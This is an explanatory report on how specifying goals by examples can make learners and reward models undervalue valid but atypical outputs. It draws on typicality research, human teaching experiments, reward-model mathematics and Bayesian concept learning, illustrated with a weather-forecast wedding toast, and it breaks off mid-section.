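# Prototype bias when goals are specified by examples rather than rules

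## What it means to specify a goal by examples

Specifying a goal by examples means showing a learner a few outcomes that satisfy the goal and leaving it to infer what makes them satisfy it. The alternative is to state what counts as success, and machine learning uses both methods. Prototype bias is the tendency of a learner, or of a person rating its work, to score valid outcomes lower the less typical they are. If people mostly show typical examples, a system that learns from them may develop this bias.

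Most wedding toasts tell an anecdote, praise the couple and ask the guests to raise a glass. But someone asked to "write a short wedding toast" could instead write a mock weather forecast, in which a warm front arrived from the north six years ago, stalled over the bride's kitchen and shows no sign of moving on. This is a valid toast because it is short, it is about the couple and the guests can drink to it, though hardly anyone would offer it as an example of one.

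### Five toasts or one sentence

Someone who wants such toasts from a system could give it a written rule, such as "a speech of under two minutes that honors the couple and gives the guests something to drink to". The forecast satisfies this rule, although the rule's writer never thought of forecasts. Or they could give the system five sample toasts. If all five contain an anecdote, the samples don't show whether a toast needs an anecdote or only tends to have one.

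Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020), in *Show or Tell?*, studied the same ambiguity with colored shapes. A learner steered a robot around a screen collecting objects, and between rounds a teacher helped by either typing messages or playing the level while the learner watched. When a teacher picks up a pink circle, the learner can't tell whether its color mattered, its shape, or both. When both players saw the same display, the two methods worked about equally well (mean final scores of 100 for messages and 98 for demonstration). When the experimenters hid the colors and shapes from the teacher, messages fell to 59, no better than having no teacher, while demonstration held at 105. A rule therefore works only as well as the vocabulary the two sides share. But only learners who got messages from teachers who could see the colors and shapes correctly weighted pink circles, the most valuable objects.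 Those who watched demonstrations tended to conclude that circles of any color are good, which is generalizing too broadly, the opposite of the error this report discusses.

The better method also seems to depend on the task. In simulations with artificial agents, *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) found that demonstration worked better on easy tasks and language on hard ones. The survey *Large Language Model Instruction Following* (2023) describes an experiment in which language models of that period were given both a detailed task definition and a few examples, but relied on the examples and even disregarded the definition.

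*Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) describes DITTO, a method that trains a language model on fewer than ten texts from one user, such as emails. The model writes its own versions and is then trained on comparisons between texts. In 70 percent of the comparisons, DITTO ranks the user's text above the model's current attempt. In 20 percent it ranks the user's text above an older attempt, and in the remaining 10 percent it ranks a later attempt above an earlier one. DITTO outperformed several other methods, including ordinary prompting with examples, by an average of 19 percentage points in win rate.

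If the model wrote a good weather-forecast toast, DITTO would rank it below the user's sample without anyone having read it. Shaikh and colleagues justify this ranking on the grounds that the user's writing should earn at least as much reward on average as the model's. Even if that is true, a particular output can be as good as the sample it loses to. This may not matter much for their purpose, since someone who wants emails in their own voice has reason to count a different voice as a fault, but someone who just wants a toast has no such reason.

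### Rewards and reward models

A reward is the score that a system learns to increase. In a video game, the reward can be the points on the screen. No formula scores toasts, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to score them. It learns from human judgments to predict how good an output is, and its prediction serves as the reward. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) calls the reward model a proxy for what people want.

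The usual version starts from pairs. People see two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and the model learns to give each answer a single score r such that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If two toasts have equal scores, the model predicts a 50–50 split. If one toast leads by one point, the model predicts that it wins about 73 percent of the time, and a two-point lead raises that to about 88 percent. Lambert points out that only differences count, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. A reward model of this kind can therefore rank the forecast toast below the anecdote, but it has no built-in score below which something no longer counts as a toast.

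### Typical and valid

The standard account of typicality comes from *Family Resemblances*, by the psychologists Rosch and Mervis (1975). They took from Wittgenstein the idea that the things a word covers need not share any one feature. They may overlap like the strings AB, BC, CD and DE, where each string shares a letter with a neighbor but no letter appears in all of them. Rosch and Mervis proposed that the members people find most typical are those whose features recur most widely among the category's other members.

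To test this, they chose six categories, such as furniture and vehicles, with twenty items in each, and had 400 students list the items' attributes. Each attribute's weight was the number of items in the category that had it, from 1 to 20, and an item's family resemblance score was the sum of its attributes' weights. These scores had rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.94 with other people's ratings of how well each item fitted their idea of the category.

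In Rosch and Mervis's study, the five most typical vehicles (car, truck, bus, motorcycle, train) had 36 attributes in common, and the five least typical had 2. For clothing, the figures were 21 and 0. Rosch and Mervis used this to explain why people feel sure that all members of a category share many features even when they cannot name any. They suggested that people think of the best examples, which do share many features. Similarly, a learner who sees only five typical toasts will find an anecdote, praise and a raised glass in every one, so these features look like requirements.

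An item is also less typical of its category when it shares features with other categories. In an experiment with invented categories of letter strings, Rosch and Mervis found that people made more errors learning strings that shared more letters with a contrasting category, and rated those strings as less typical. The forecast toast is atypical for both reasons, since it lacks features that most toasts have and has many features of weather reports.

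An atypical member of a category can still be a full member. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, discusses an argument by Osherson and Smith that robins and penguins are both fully birds, but robins are more typical, so membership and typicality must be different measures and must reflect different mental processes. Hampton accepts that the measures differ but denies that the processes must. In his threshold model, both depend on similarity to a prototype. As similarity rises, the degree of membership climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays flat, while typicality keeps rising. Data on 482 items in 17 categories fit the model well.

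The dispute over mental processes doesn't need to be resolved here, because both views imply the same standard for a reward. If Hampton is right, similarity to the usual examples is a fair guide to validity up to the threshold, but more similarity beyond it doesn't add validity. A score meant to measure validity should also stop rising at the threshold, since any further increase would measure typicality.

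It is harder to say which items are past the threshold. The least typical vehicles in the study by Rosch and Mervis were a horse, a blimp, skates, a wheelbarrow and an elevator, and a person could reasonably deny that some of these are vehicles. Membership is less ambiguous in the part of the study that used pictures. For cars, chairs and four other kinds of object, judges picked a "worst example" that people would still clearly call a car or a chair, then filled in the range between worst and best. Typicality still followed shared features, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.94. So typicality varies a great deal even where nobody doubts membership, and those are the cases that matter for prototype bias.

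### Central, ideal or frequent

So far, "typical" has meant central, or close to the average of the category. Barsalou (1985), in *Ideals, central tendency, and frequency of instantiation as determinants of graded structure*, compared ordinary categories with categories that people form around a goal. Closeness to the average predicted typicality ratings only in the ordinary categories. Closeness to an ideal, and people's estimates of how often they meet the item as a member of the category, predicted them in both. *Ad Hoc Categories*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, gives the example of foods to eat on a diet. The ideal is zero calories, which few such foods reach, so the best example is far from the average one. Dieciuc and Folstein (2018), in their review *Typicality*, account for both findings by distinguishing a stable kind of typicality, based on shared features, from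 a flexible kind, based on how well an item suits the purpose at hand.

The evidence on frequency is less clear. Rosch and Mervis thought frequency probably contributes to typicality, but they cited a measure of item frequency that did not correlate with typicality. Barsalou asked people for their own impressions of frequency, which may differ from what that measure captured.

The three senses of "typical" can pick out three different toasts. The central toast has an anecdote, praise and a raised glass. The frequent one may be a stock line that guests hear at every wedding. The ideal one best serves the purpose of a toast, and for some couples it could be something as unusual as a weather forecast. A reward that favors ideal toasts is working as intended, but one that favors central or frequent toasts over others that serve the purpose equally well has a prototype bias. A finding that "typical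 outputs score higher" doesn't distinguish these cases unless we know which sense was measured.

### How much an atypical toast can lose

A valid but atypical toast is *ranked lower* if it scores below a typical toast that is no better. It is *rejected* if it scores as a failure, which requires a pass mark or a grader that marks toasts only as right or wrong. It is *eliminated* if the system no longer produces it after training.

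It is tempting to read these as steps on one staircase, but the mathematics of training does not quite support that. Developers commonly subtract from the reward a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with. For that objective, *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum:

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β),

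where β sets the strength of the penalty. Say that the starting model writes forecast toasts 2 percent of the time and anecdote toasts otherwise, and that the forecast scores one point lower. With β = 1 its share drops to about 0.75 percent. With β = 0.1 it drops to roughly one in a million.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that under such a penalty, any output that has some probability at the start still has some at the optimum. A lower-ranked toast therefore always remains possible, but a user who asks for ten toasts will not notice the difference between a probability of one in a million and zero.

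Training can also eliminate a toast that scores as well as its rivals. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers rewards that give every valid output the same mark. It predicts that training will narrow to fewer and fewer valid outputs if β is small and the model cannot represent the ideal spread of answers exactly. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes this pressure to maximizing average reward, which the drift penalty only opposes, and proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its probability. So if forecast toasts vanish after training, that is weak evidence that the reward was biased against them unless their scores were also lower.

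### A chain of three links

The claim that examples lead to prototype bias has three steps. People supply typical examples, the learner generalizes narrowly from them, and the resulting reward penalizes valid outcomes that lie outside what it learned. Each step can be true or false independently of the others, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the whole claim. For instance, if people asked for birds name robins before penguins, that is evidence about which examples people supply, but not about how a learner generalizes from them or what the reward penalizes.

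Demonstrators seem to vary in how informative their examples are. In *Showing versus Doing* (2016), people moved across a grid of tiles, either just doing the task or showing someone else how it worked. Those who were showing spread their visits more evenly over the colored tiles and retraced their steps far more often (1.38 revisits on average, against 0.10). People may therefore make an effort to be informative when they teach. In the game that Sumers and colleagues devised, by contrast, most demonstrators simply played as well as they could, so their learners saw little besides ideal examples.

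Five near-identical toasts may not make a learner narrow, since it may already have learned from other sources that toasts come in many forms. Even a narrow learner may not produce a harmful reward if every output above a modest threshold gets the full score. The penalty can also occur without near-identical examples or a narrow learner, because DITTO ranks the user's samples above the model's own attempts however varied those samples are.

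The same bias can also arise without examples. When people judge what the system writes, as they do when they supply comparisons for a reward model, they may favor what sounds familiar, and even a mild preference could have a large effect. Suppose raters choose the anecdote over an equally good forecast 60 percent of the time. By the formula for preferences, the gap between the two is about 0.4 points. With β = 0.1, training to the optimum would reduce forecast toasts from one in fifty to about one in 2,800, even though raters preferred the forecast 40 percent of the time.

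## Which examples people give when they list or teach

The argument for prototype bias starts with the claim that people who specify a goal by examples give mostly typical ones. Psychologists have tested this with listing experiments, in which people name members of a category as they come to mind, and teaching experiments, in which people choose examples for a learner who doesn't know the category yet. People mostly list typical members, but their choices when teaching are harder to predict. In one experiment, teachers often picked the least typical members available.

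### Listing from memory

Banks and Connell (2022), in *Category production norms for 117 concrete and abstract categories*, asked 60 native English speakers to name aloud as many members of a category as they could in 60 seconds. The categories ranged from birds and kitchen utensils to crimes and political systems, and 20 people answered for each category. Another 127 people then rated most of the answers from 1 to 5 on how good an example of the category each was.

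The more typical a member was, the more people named it (a rank correlation of 0.55) and the more people named it first (0.41). Typical members also came somewhat earlier in the lists (−0.30 with average position), and people who named them first did so a little faster (−0.25 with response time). Banks and Connell cite studies going back to 1976 that also found typicality predicted how often and how early people name something. In the new data, typicality predicted what people listed moderately well and the order fairly weakly.

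The correlation of 0.55 may be too low, because Banks and Connell left out every answer that only one person gave. These made up 3,030 of the 5,475 distinct answers and about one in six of all responses. Some were probably just very specific, but many must have been unusual members of their category, and removing them narrows the range of typicality, which can weaken the correlation. The remaining answers had an average typicality rating of 4.18 out of 5. Atypical members do turn up in lists, then, but any particular one turns up rarely. One person's list of six or seven may contain only one atypical member, while a pooled list from twenty people will contain many.

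Banks and Connell kept every answer that the speakers considered a member of the category. Some of the lowest ratings went to a cupboard as a room in a house (1.17), a rabbit as a rodent (1.42) and nine as a prime number (1.83). Raters presumably gave the last two low scores because they are wrong, so part of the correlation reflects whether answers were correct, not how typical they were.

In one minute, people list only part of most categories. Almost everyone listed all seven days of the week, but the average participant named only about 18 of the 69 animals that at least two people named, and about 7 of 27 emotions. The examples people give depend on where and when they live. For alcoholic drinks, 45 percent of the British speakers named cider, which no one named in a comparable American study. Tuna was the most common answer for fish, named by 60 percent, compared with 19 percent in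 a British study from 1983. A reward learned from listed examples would therefore depend on who listed them.

The implications of these results for goals are less clear. Raters judged how good an example each item was, which doesn't distinguish central, ideal and frequent members. The distinction matters because typicality in Barsalou's goal-based categories followed the ideal rather than the average. Most of the 117 categories are ordinary ones like birds and furniture, though a few, such as camping equipment, are close to goal-based. "A toast the guests can drink to" is also close to goal-based, so someone listing such toasts may think of the best they have heard, which may not resemble the average toast.

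### Teachers start with clear cases

Teachers also tend to start with ideal examples. In *Teaching by Examples*, Avrahami, Kareev and colleagues (1997) ran four experiments, with 90, 90, 115 and 117 participants, in which people learned a category and then taught it to someone else. The participants agreed closely on how to teach it. They usually began with several ideal members, then showed an ideal non-member, and only then showed borderline cases. For birds, this might mean a robin, a sparrow and a blackbird, then a dog, then a penguin and a bat.

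In a further experiment with 60 people, Avrahami and colleagues compared this order with sequences that emphasized the category's borders and sequences that emphasized each dimension separately. People learned most efficiently from the order that the earlier participants had produced. Opening with ideal members is therefore good teaching, at least for human learners. But the successful sequence also included borderline cases, which someone who collects only the first three examples will not see.

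Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, looked at the opening move more closely. They asked 31 people to teach a robot the idea "graspable", meaning that a person can pick the object up with one hand. Participants first laid out photographs of common objects along a ruler, from least to most graspable, and wrote on the back of each whether it counted as graspable. Then they held up cards to the robot one at a time, using as few as they felt necessary. (The robot learned nothing. It only followed movement with its gaze, which kept its behavior the same for everyone.)

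Twenty of the 31 participants began with the most graspable object, 6 with the least graspable and 5 with some other object. Nobody began near the boundary. When Khan and colleagues asked why, most said they wanted to start with clear examples.

The most graspable object lies at the end of the scale, far from the average graspable object. These teachers therefore overwhelmingly favored typical examples if "typical" means ideal, but not if it means central. This is a problem for any argument that moves from "people give typical examples" to "the learner will think everything must be average", because a learner that copied these teachers' opening examples would form an exaggerated idea of graspability.

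Teachers used about eight cards on average. Fourteen alternated between graspable and ungraspable objects, usually starting from the two ends of the scale and working inward, and another fourteen mostly moved along the scale in one direction. Three showed only graspable objects. All three were among the 16 participants allowed to talk freely, while the other 15 could say only "graspable" or "not graspable." Khan and colleagues suspect that the three thought they had already explained the rule in words and didn't need counterexamples.

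### Why extreme examples can be efficient

The classical theory of teaching recommends the opposite opening. If a learner considers only graspability, two cards just either side of the boundary settle where it lies, and all other cards are superfluous. Khan and colleagues reply that a learner is likely to notice many other things about the objects, such as their color. They imagine a learner that considers rules with a cutoff on a single feature, and picks at random among the rules that fit the cards so far. Let all features run from 0 to 1, with the true cutoff for graspability at ½. After one graspable card at position a and one ungraspable card at position b, the learner's expected error is

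((½ − b)² + (a − ½)² + c) / (2(a − b + c)),

where c is the total difference between the two cards on all the irrelevant features.

For two cards right at the boundary, a and b are both ½, so the error is c/2c, or 50 percent, which is no better than guessing. The cards barely differ in graspability, so nearly every rule that separates them relies on some other feature. For the two extreme cards, a = 1 and b = 0. If there is one irrelevant feature and the cards differ on it by a third, the error falls to 31 percent. With nine such features it is 44 percent, still better than the boundary pair. The classical advice gives a lower error only when there are no irrelevant features, close to zero against 25 percent for the extreme pair. Khan and colleagues prove that the best opening pair moves toward the two extremes as the number of irrelevant features grows.

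So a teacher has good reason to start with ideal examples, because they show the learner which feature matters. But they don't show where the cutoff is. Someone who has seen a spoon and a sofa knows that the lesson is about whether things can be picked up, but not whether a watermelon counts. Whether the learner then rejects the watermelon depends on how the learner generalizes, which is the second link in the chain.

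### Choosing one example or several

*What Makes a Good Example?* (Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette, 2026) provides the clearest evidence against the first link. The study used three invented species, called daxes, veps and bems, each shown as a series of pictures that changed gradually from one creature into another. Twenty-four adults imagined that they were astrobiologists training new staff. They saw a range of pictures from a species and could pick only one, two or three of them for teaching. Each person made three selections of each size.

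When people could pick only one picture, they chose the midpoint in 26.4 percent of trials and each of the two endpoints in 12.5 percent. On average, their choices were slightly closer to the midpoint than random picks would be, but the difference was not reliable (p = .15). With so few participants, this result is compatible with either no preference for the center or a modest one. The average may also combine two groups of people, since Qiu and colleagues observe that many favored a central picture while some preferred the extremes.

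When people could pick two or three examples, they spread them out. Their pairs were farther apart than random pairs by 22.5 percent of the species' range, and the widest gap within a set of three exceeded chance by 33.8 percent. The most popular pair was the two endpoints, and the most popular set of three was the endpoints plus the midpoint. Unlike the most graspable object, the endpoints are atypical in the sense of being far from the average. They are still clearly valid examples, because the experimenters had told participants that every picture showed a dax.

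Qiu and colleagues then asked which selection rule best describes these choices, using two image-recognition networks to measure how similar the pictures were. A prototype rule picks the pictures that are most similar on average to all the others. A coverage rule picks a set that includes a close match for every picture in the range. Both rules choose the same picture when only one is allowed, so a person who picks the midpoint may be favoring the prototype or just trying to cover the whole species with one picture. When two are allowed, the prototype rule picks two near the middle, while the coverage rule picks pictures farther out. The prototype rule fitted people's choices badly. With one of the networks, its average error for pairs was 0.425, against 0.063 for a rule that combined coverage with distance between the pictures.

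This suggests that people may choose a central example as a compromise when they can give only one. A person asked for a single example of a wedding toast might give the anecdote for this reason, and would have added the weather forecast if allowed a second.

### Range in view, number of examples and intent to teach

At least three things could explain why people spread out their daxes but list robins before penguins. The people teaching daxes could see the whole range, they could give several examples as a set, and they were trying to teach. Three further experiments help separate these explanations.

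In *Does active learning lead to better teaching of novel perceptual categories?*, Stanciu and Fiser (2024) taught 80 adults to sort pictures of antennas, drawn as circles with a line through them, by circle size, line angle or both. Participants then designed up to six labeled antennas to teach an imaginary beginner. They were "overly conservative" and gave the least ambiguous examples, although a model of ideal teaching predicted examples close to the category boundary.

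In the second, Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) had people teach a virtual robot to tell polar bears from other animals (*Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*). The screen showed all 50 photographs, 25 of them of polar bears. Participants who got no advice about teaching concentrated on a few prototypical polar bears.

The third study is more favorable to human teachers. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching*, asked 100 people without special training to photograph three objects of the same kind, such as three cereals, 30 times each so that a program could learn to tell them apart. Most thought variety was important and varied the object's apparent size, the viewpoint, the place and the lighting. A few thought consistency was better and took almost identical pictures.

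| Experiment | Whole range in view | Examples | Non-members to rule out | What people gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banks and Connell | No | As many as possible in 60 seconds | No | Typical members more often and somewhat earlier |
| Khan and colleagues | Yes | As few as needed, about 8 | Yes | Usually the most graspable object first |
| Qiu and colleagues, one example | Yes | 1 | No | The midpoint most often, but not reliably |
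| Qiu and colleagues, two or three | Yes | 2 or 3 | No | Widely spaced members |
| Stanciu and Fiser | No | Up to 6 | Yes | The least ambiguous members |
| Cakmak and Thomaz, polar bears | Yes | No fixed number | Yes | A few prototypical members |
| Hong and colleagues | No | 30 per object | Yes | Varied views of one object |

Seeing the whole range of a category is not enough to make people choose varied examples. The polar bear teachers could see every photograph and still kept to a few prototypes, and the graspability teachers also had every card in front of them. A full view does make unusual members harder to overlook, since someone who lists birds has to remember that penguins exist, while someone who looks at a row of daxes can see the odd ones. But people may not need a full view to give varied examples, because Hong's participants varied their pictures without one. That evidence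 is limited, though, because they were told to train a program that works "anywhere, anytime, for anyone" and promised extra money for robustness. Photographing one box of cereal from many sides is also a very different task from thinking of many kinds of toast.

The number of examples is a better-supported explanation, because Qiu and colleagues varied it while keeping the people and the pictures the same. The shift away from the midpoint came with the second example, and a third added almost nothing. But the antenna teachers had six examples and stayed with the safe ones, so people who can give more examples don't always go beyond the safe ones. Their choices may depend on whether they pick the examples as a set or one at a time. Someone who knows they have exactly two daxes to choose can use one to cover what the other leaves out. The graspability teachers showed their cards one by one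 and tried to use few, so each card had to be useful even if it was the last.

In theory, the intent to teach should matter a great deal. In the standard model, which *Showing versus Doing* sets out, the probability that a helpful teacher shows some set of examples d is

P(d) ∝ P(learner infers the goal from d)^k,

where k measures how selective the teacher is. At k = 0 the teacher picks at random, and as k grows the teacher settles on whatever is most likely to get the idea across. Suppose the idea is "even numbers". A random draw is exactly as likely to produce 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202, but a beginner who sees the first set will probably conclude that the lesson is about the number 2. A helpful teacher therefore shows the second. People do seem to teach somewhat like this, and in an experiment by Shafto and Goodman with rectangles their choices correlated strongly with the model's predictions.

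Everyone in the table except the people listing examples was trying to teach, yet their choices ranged from near-duplicates to opposite extremes, so intent alone can't explain the variation. Intent could explain part of the difference between listing and teaching, but the listing experiment also differed from the others in its categories and in what people could see.

What the teacher knows about the learner may matter more. In *Teaching by examples* (Kareev and Avrahami, 1995), 96 people taught a rule about number series to someone whose wrong guess they knew. The teachers gave many examples that refuted the guess, and did so more readily when it was too narrow than when it was too broad. If the rule is "any increasing numbers" and the learner's guess is "numbers that go up by two", then 3, 11, 50 fits the rule and refutes the guess. A learner with a prototype bias needs valid examples like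 this one, from outside their idea of the rule. People can evidently produce them easily once they know what the learner has missed, but someone who writes five sample toasts for a system usually doesn't know what the system will infer from them.

Besides range, number and intent, the experiments in the table differ in whether teachers had to distinguish the category from something else. Qiu's participants saw only daxes, while nearly all the other teachers had to make such a distinction. An unusual polar bear might look like a seal, and a teacher who had only just learned the rule might mislabel an antenna near the boundary. Clear examples avoid both risks. This difference could well be the main reason people chose varied daxes but not varied polar bears, but none of these experiments varied it while holding the rest constant. A direct test would ask some people to name five birds and others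 to choose five birds for someone who has never seen one. Half of each group would be shown the full range of birds, some with a few bats included and some without.

Until someone runs such a test, the safest conclusion is that the first link depends on the task. It holds when people list examples from memory, and it holds for the opening examples of a lesson if "typical" means "ideal". It fails when people choose a small set from a visible range of undisputed members. Writing five toasts into an empty text box is probably most like listing, because the writer has to think of each toast unaided and sees no range to cover. Emails that someone wrote last month fit none of these cases, because their author was not choosing examples of anything.

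### Whether instructions improve the examples

If people's examples depend on the task, changing the task should change the examples, and the easiest change is to tell people what to do. In an early attempt, *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2010) asked 24 people to teach a robot the concept "house" with paper shapes. A house was a pink triangle above a square, and neither the color of the square nor the size of either piece mattered, so the most informative second example is a house that changes the square's color and both sizes. Only 2 of the 24 people ever gave an example that changed all three.

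Cakmak and Thomaz then tried two instructions with a simulated robot. They told ten people to use as few examples and questions as possible, which hardly changed the kinds of examples they gave. They told another ten to show one example, then to "change everything that doesn't matter" and show another, and finally to change the properties that do matter one by one. Seven of these ten followed the advice for the positive examples. They did worse with the negative ones, often changing the same property again when they should have moved on to the next.

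In the first of the larger 2014 experiments, 160 people taught a virtual robot a type of face, such as an angry one, by setting features like the shape of the brow and mouth. Half got step-by-step instructions like those above. The others got none, but could earn extra money by training the best robot with the fewest examples. After as many examples as a perfect teacher would need, the robot classified 82 percent of faces correctly with guided teachers and 39 percent with unguided ones. It answered "Not sure" for the rest, because it was built to classify a face only when it was certain. By the end, 41 of the 80 guided teachers and 17 of the 80 unguided ones had given examples that fitted only the right concept.

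Looser advice helped too. In a second experiment on faces, Cakmak and Thomaz told people only to make their positive examples as different as possible and their negative ones as similar as possible to the positives. The results fell between those of the other two groups. In the polar bear task, teachers given the same advice spread their choices more evenly over the 25 photographs. The robot was also more accurate after five examples, although the difference was barely significant (p = .046) and disappeared by the end of the lesson. In the last experiment, people drew the Greek letter alpha with a mouse instead of choosing from existing examples. Here guidance improved final accuracy too, which is encouraging for anyone who collects examples that people must write themselves.

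Practice seems to help people less than advice does. Hong's participants could test the program they had trained, say what they would do differently and train it again from scratch for a possible bonus. Most kept their original strategy. They also tended to leave unusual cases out of their tests, so a program that had learned to recognize their cereal only in typical cases could pass.

Only 17 of the 80 people given step-by-step instructions for faces followed them perfectly. All the difficulties they reported were with the negative examples, where they lost track of the original face or of which features they had already changed. These difficulties matter less when people specify a goal through positive examples alone, since they found varying the positives easy.

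A more serious limit is that the advice to "change everything that doesn't matter" helps only people who know what matters. The face teachers knew because the experimenters had told them which features defined an angry face, and the program highlighted those features. But people often give examples because they can't state the rule. Someone who has never considered a toast without an anecdote won't think to leave the anecdote out, even if the instructions firmly ask for variety.

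People also choose examples that vary in the features they themselves notice. Cakmak and Thomaz told the guided polar bear teachers that the robot classified animals by color, and these teachers picked more animals in snow. But they also kept choosing a certain panda as an animal easily confused with a polar bear, even though the robot compared only color patterns and by that measure the two were not at all close.

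## How a learner generalizes from a few typical examples

How narrowly a learner generalizes from typical examples depends partly on how it believes someone chose them. The same three examples can leave one learner undecided about a goal and make another nearly certain that the goal allows very little. Cognitive scientists often study this through Bayesian concept learning, in which a learner considers several versions of a concept, gives each a probability, and revises the probabilities as it sees more examples.

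### Three toasts of similar length

Suppose a learner has to work out which lengths someone would accept for a wedding toast. It considers only two possible goals and initially thinks they are equally likely. The narrow goal allows 9 to 13 sentences (five lengths), and the broad goal allows 1 to 20 (twenty lengths). The learner then gets a sample toast of 11 sentences, which fits both goals.

Bayes' rule gives the new probability of each goal:

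P(h | d) = P(d | h) P(h) / Σ P(d | h′) P(h′)

Here h is a possible goal, d is the set of examples, and the sum runs over every goal the learner considers. The starting probabilities P(h) are 50 percent each, so the result depends only on P(d | h), the probability that the person would give these examples if h were the goal. The learner can't calculate P(d | h) without assuming something about how people choose examples.

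A common assumption, called strong sampling, is that the examples are drawn at random from everything that satisfies the goal. The chance of drawing an 11-sentence toast is then 1 in 5 under the narrow goal and 1 in 20 under the broad one. This favors the narrow goal by 4 to 1, so its probability rises from 50 to 80 percent. If the person adds toasts of 10 and 12 sentences, the odds become 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1, or 98.5 percent. The probability that a 17-sentence toast is valid falls from 50 percent to 20 percent after the first example, and to 1.5 percent after all three.

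This is good reasoning if the person drew at random, since three random draws from the broad goal would all land between 9 and 13 only once in 64 times. But the person may name middling lengths whatever the range. They would then offer 10, 11 and 12 for either goal, and a learner that knew this would stay at 50 percent however many such toasts it saw. The learner that assumes strong sampling becomes more confident instead. Two more toasts of about the same length would take it to 99.9 percent, so more typical examples make its error worse. The error comes from a wrong belief about how the person chose the examples, since the examples are all valid and the arithmetic is right.

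Even a slight suspicion that the person picks only typical examples helps keep the learner from becoming too sure of the narrow goal. If the learner gives a 10 percent chance to this person always picking from 10, 11 and 12, and 90 percent to strong sampling, the three toasts leave the narrow goal at 74 percent instead of 98.5. After ten toasts, all of 10 to 12 sentences, it falls back to about 51 percent, because ten random draws would probably have included a 9 or a 13 even if the narrow goal were correct.

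Real goals usually differ in size by much more than a factor of four. *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions* gives the example of someone who learns that dogs and wolves share a property and wonders whether all canines or all mammals have it. With 36 species of canine and 5,000 of mammal, strong sampling favors canines by almost 20,000 to 1 after only two examples. There must be vastly more possible toasts than toasts with an anecdote, praise and a raised glass, so a learner that assumed strong sampling would settle on the conventional kind almost at once, unless it began with a strong expectation of variety.

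### The size principle

Tenenbaum's *Bayesian modeling of human concept learning* calls this preference for small hypotheses the size principle. If a concept covers |h| equally likely items, the probability of drawing n particular examples from it is 1/|h|ⁿ, so the advantage of a smaller concept grows exponentially with the number of examples.

The principle doesn't apply under weak sampling, where someone picks items without regard to the concept and then labels them as valid or invalid. If the learner proposes a length of 11 and the person says yes, that answer is equally likely under both goals, so it doesn't favor either.

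Most learners consider more than two possible ranges. For a learner that considers every unbroken range and has no expectation about its size, Tenenbaum's model gives a simple formula in one dimension:

P(new item is valid) = (r / (r + g))ⁿ⁻¹

where r is the distance between the two most extreme examples and g is the gap between the new item and the nearest example, or zero if the new item lies between the two extremes. After toasts of 10, 11 and 12 sentences, a 20-sentence toast has a probability of (2/10)², or 4 percent. After toasts of 3, 11 and 18 sentences it has (15/17)², or 78 percent. The number of examples is the same in both cases. A person who spreads examples out, as Qiu's participants did with their daxes, therefore protects valid but unusual outcomes even from a learner that wrongly assumes random draws.

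Tenenbaum tested the model by showing six people dots on a screen that stood for healthy levels of insulin and cholesterol. He told them that the dots were random examples from a rectangle of healthy levels and asked them to draw the rectangle. Over 216 trials, he varied the number of dots from 2 to 50 and how widely they were spread. People's rectangles reached further beyond the dots when the dots were more spread out, and less far when there were more dots. This doesn't match a learner that always draws the tightest box around the dots, which would never go beyond them, or one that assumes weak sampling, which would go beyond them by the same distance every time.

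*Word learning as category formation* describes experiments in which people who hear a new word for one dalmatian usually extend it to all dogs, while people who hear it for several dalmatians tend to keep it for dalmatians. The paper also argues that processes other than Bayesian inference could produce this narrowing, so the match between people's behavior and the Bayesian formula is weak evidence that people reason about how the examples were sampled at all.

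Better evidence comes from experiments that keep the examples the same and change only the account of where they came from. *The Intentional Selection Assumption* discusses a word-learning experiment by Xu and Tenenbaum, in which learners tended to generalize differently depending on whether the person who picked the examples knew what the word meant. *Sampling Assumptions Affect Use of Indirect Negative Evidence in Language Learning* reports a similar effect with an artificial language. Some participants got grammatical sentences from a speaker of the language, while others guessed whether each sentence was grammatical and got feedback. Both groups saw the same sentences, but those who learned from a speaker were more inclined to treat a construction they had never seen as ungrammatical. By the same logic, when every sample toast includes an anecdote, a learner may take that as evidence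 that anecdotes are compulsory, but only if it thinks the samples came from the full range of valid toasts.

More examples do not always narrow a concept either. Hendrickson, Perfors and colleagues (2019), in *Sample size, number of categories and sampling assumptions*, point out that the leading models make opposite predictions. Models of generalization predict that extra examples of a category make people less willing to extend it to a new item, while models of categorization, where people sort items between categories, predict that they make people more willing. People also behaved differently in the two kinds of task. Narrowing is most likely for a learner that sees only valid toasts.

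### Expecting a helpful teacher

A learner can also assume pedagogical sampling, which means that a helpful teacher chose the examples so that the learner would infer the right goal. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe the two sides with a pair of equations:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)ᵏ

P_learner(h | d) = P_teacher(d | h) P(h) / Σ P_teacher(d | h′) P(h′)

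As before, k measures how selective the teacher is, and Shafto and colleagues set it to 1 throughout. The learner applies Bayes' rule, treating the examples as the teacher's choices rather than random draws. Because the teacher's choices and the learner's inferences depend on each other, they are calculated in turn, over and over, until the numbers stop changing.

In the toast example, expecting a helpful teacher makes the learner generalize much more narrowly. A learner that assumes only strong sampling gives the narrow goal an 80 percent chance after seeing an 11-sentence toast, and is certain of the broad goal after seeing a 17-sentence one. A helpful teacher with the broad goal in mind will therefore mostly show this learner lengths outside 9 to 13, and will choose 11 only once in 80 times. A learner that expects the teacher to choose examples this way gives the narrow goal a 94 percent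 chance after a single 11-sentence toast. Another round of the same reasoning raises this to 98 percent, and further rounds approach certainty.

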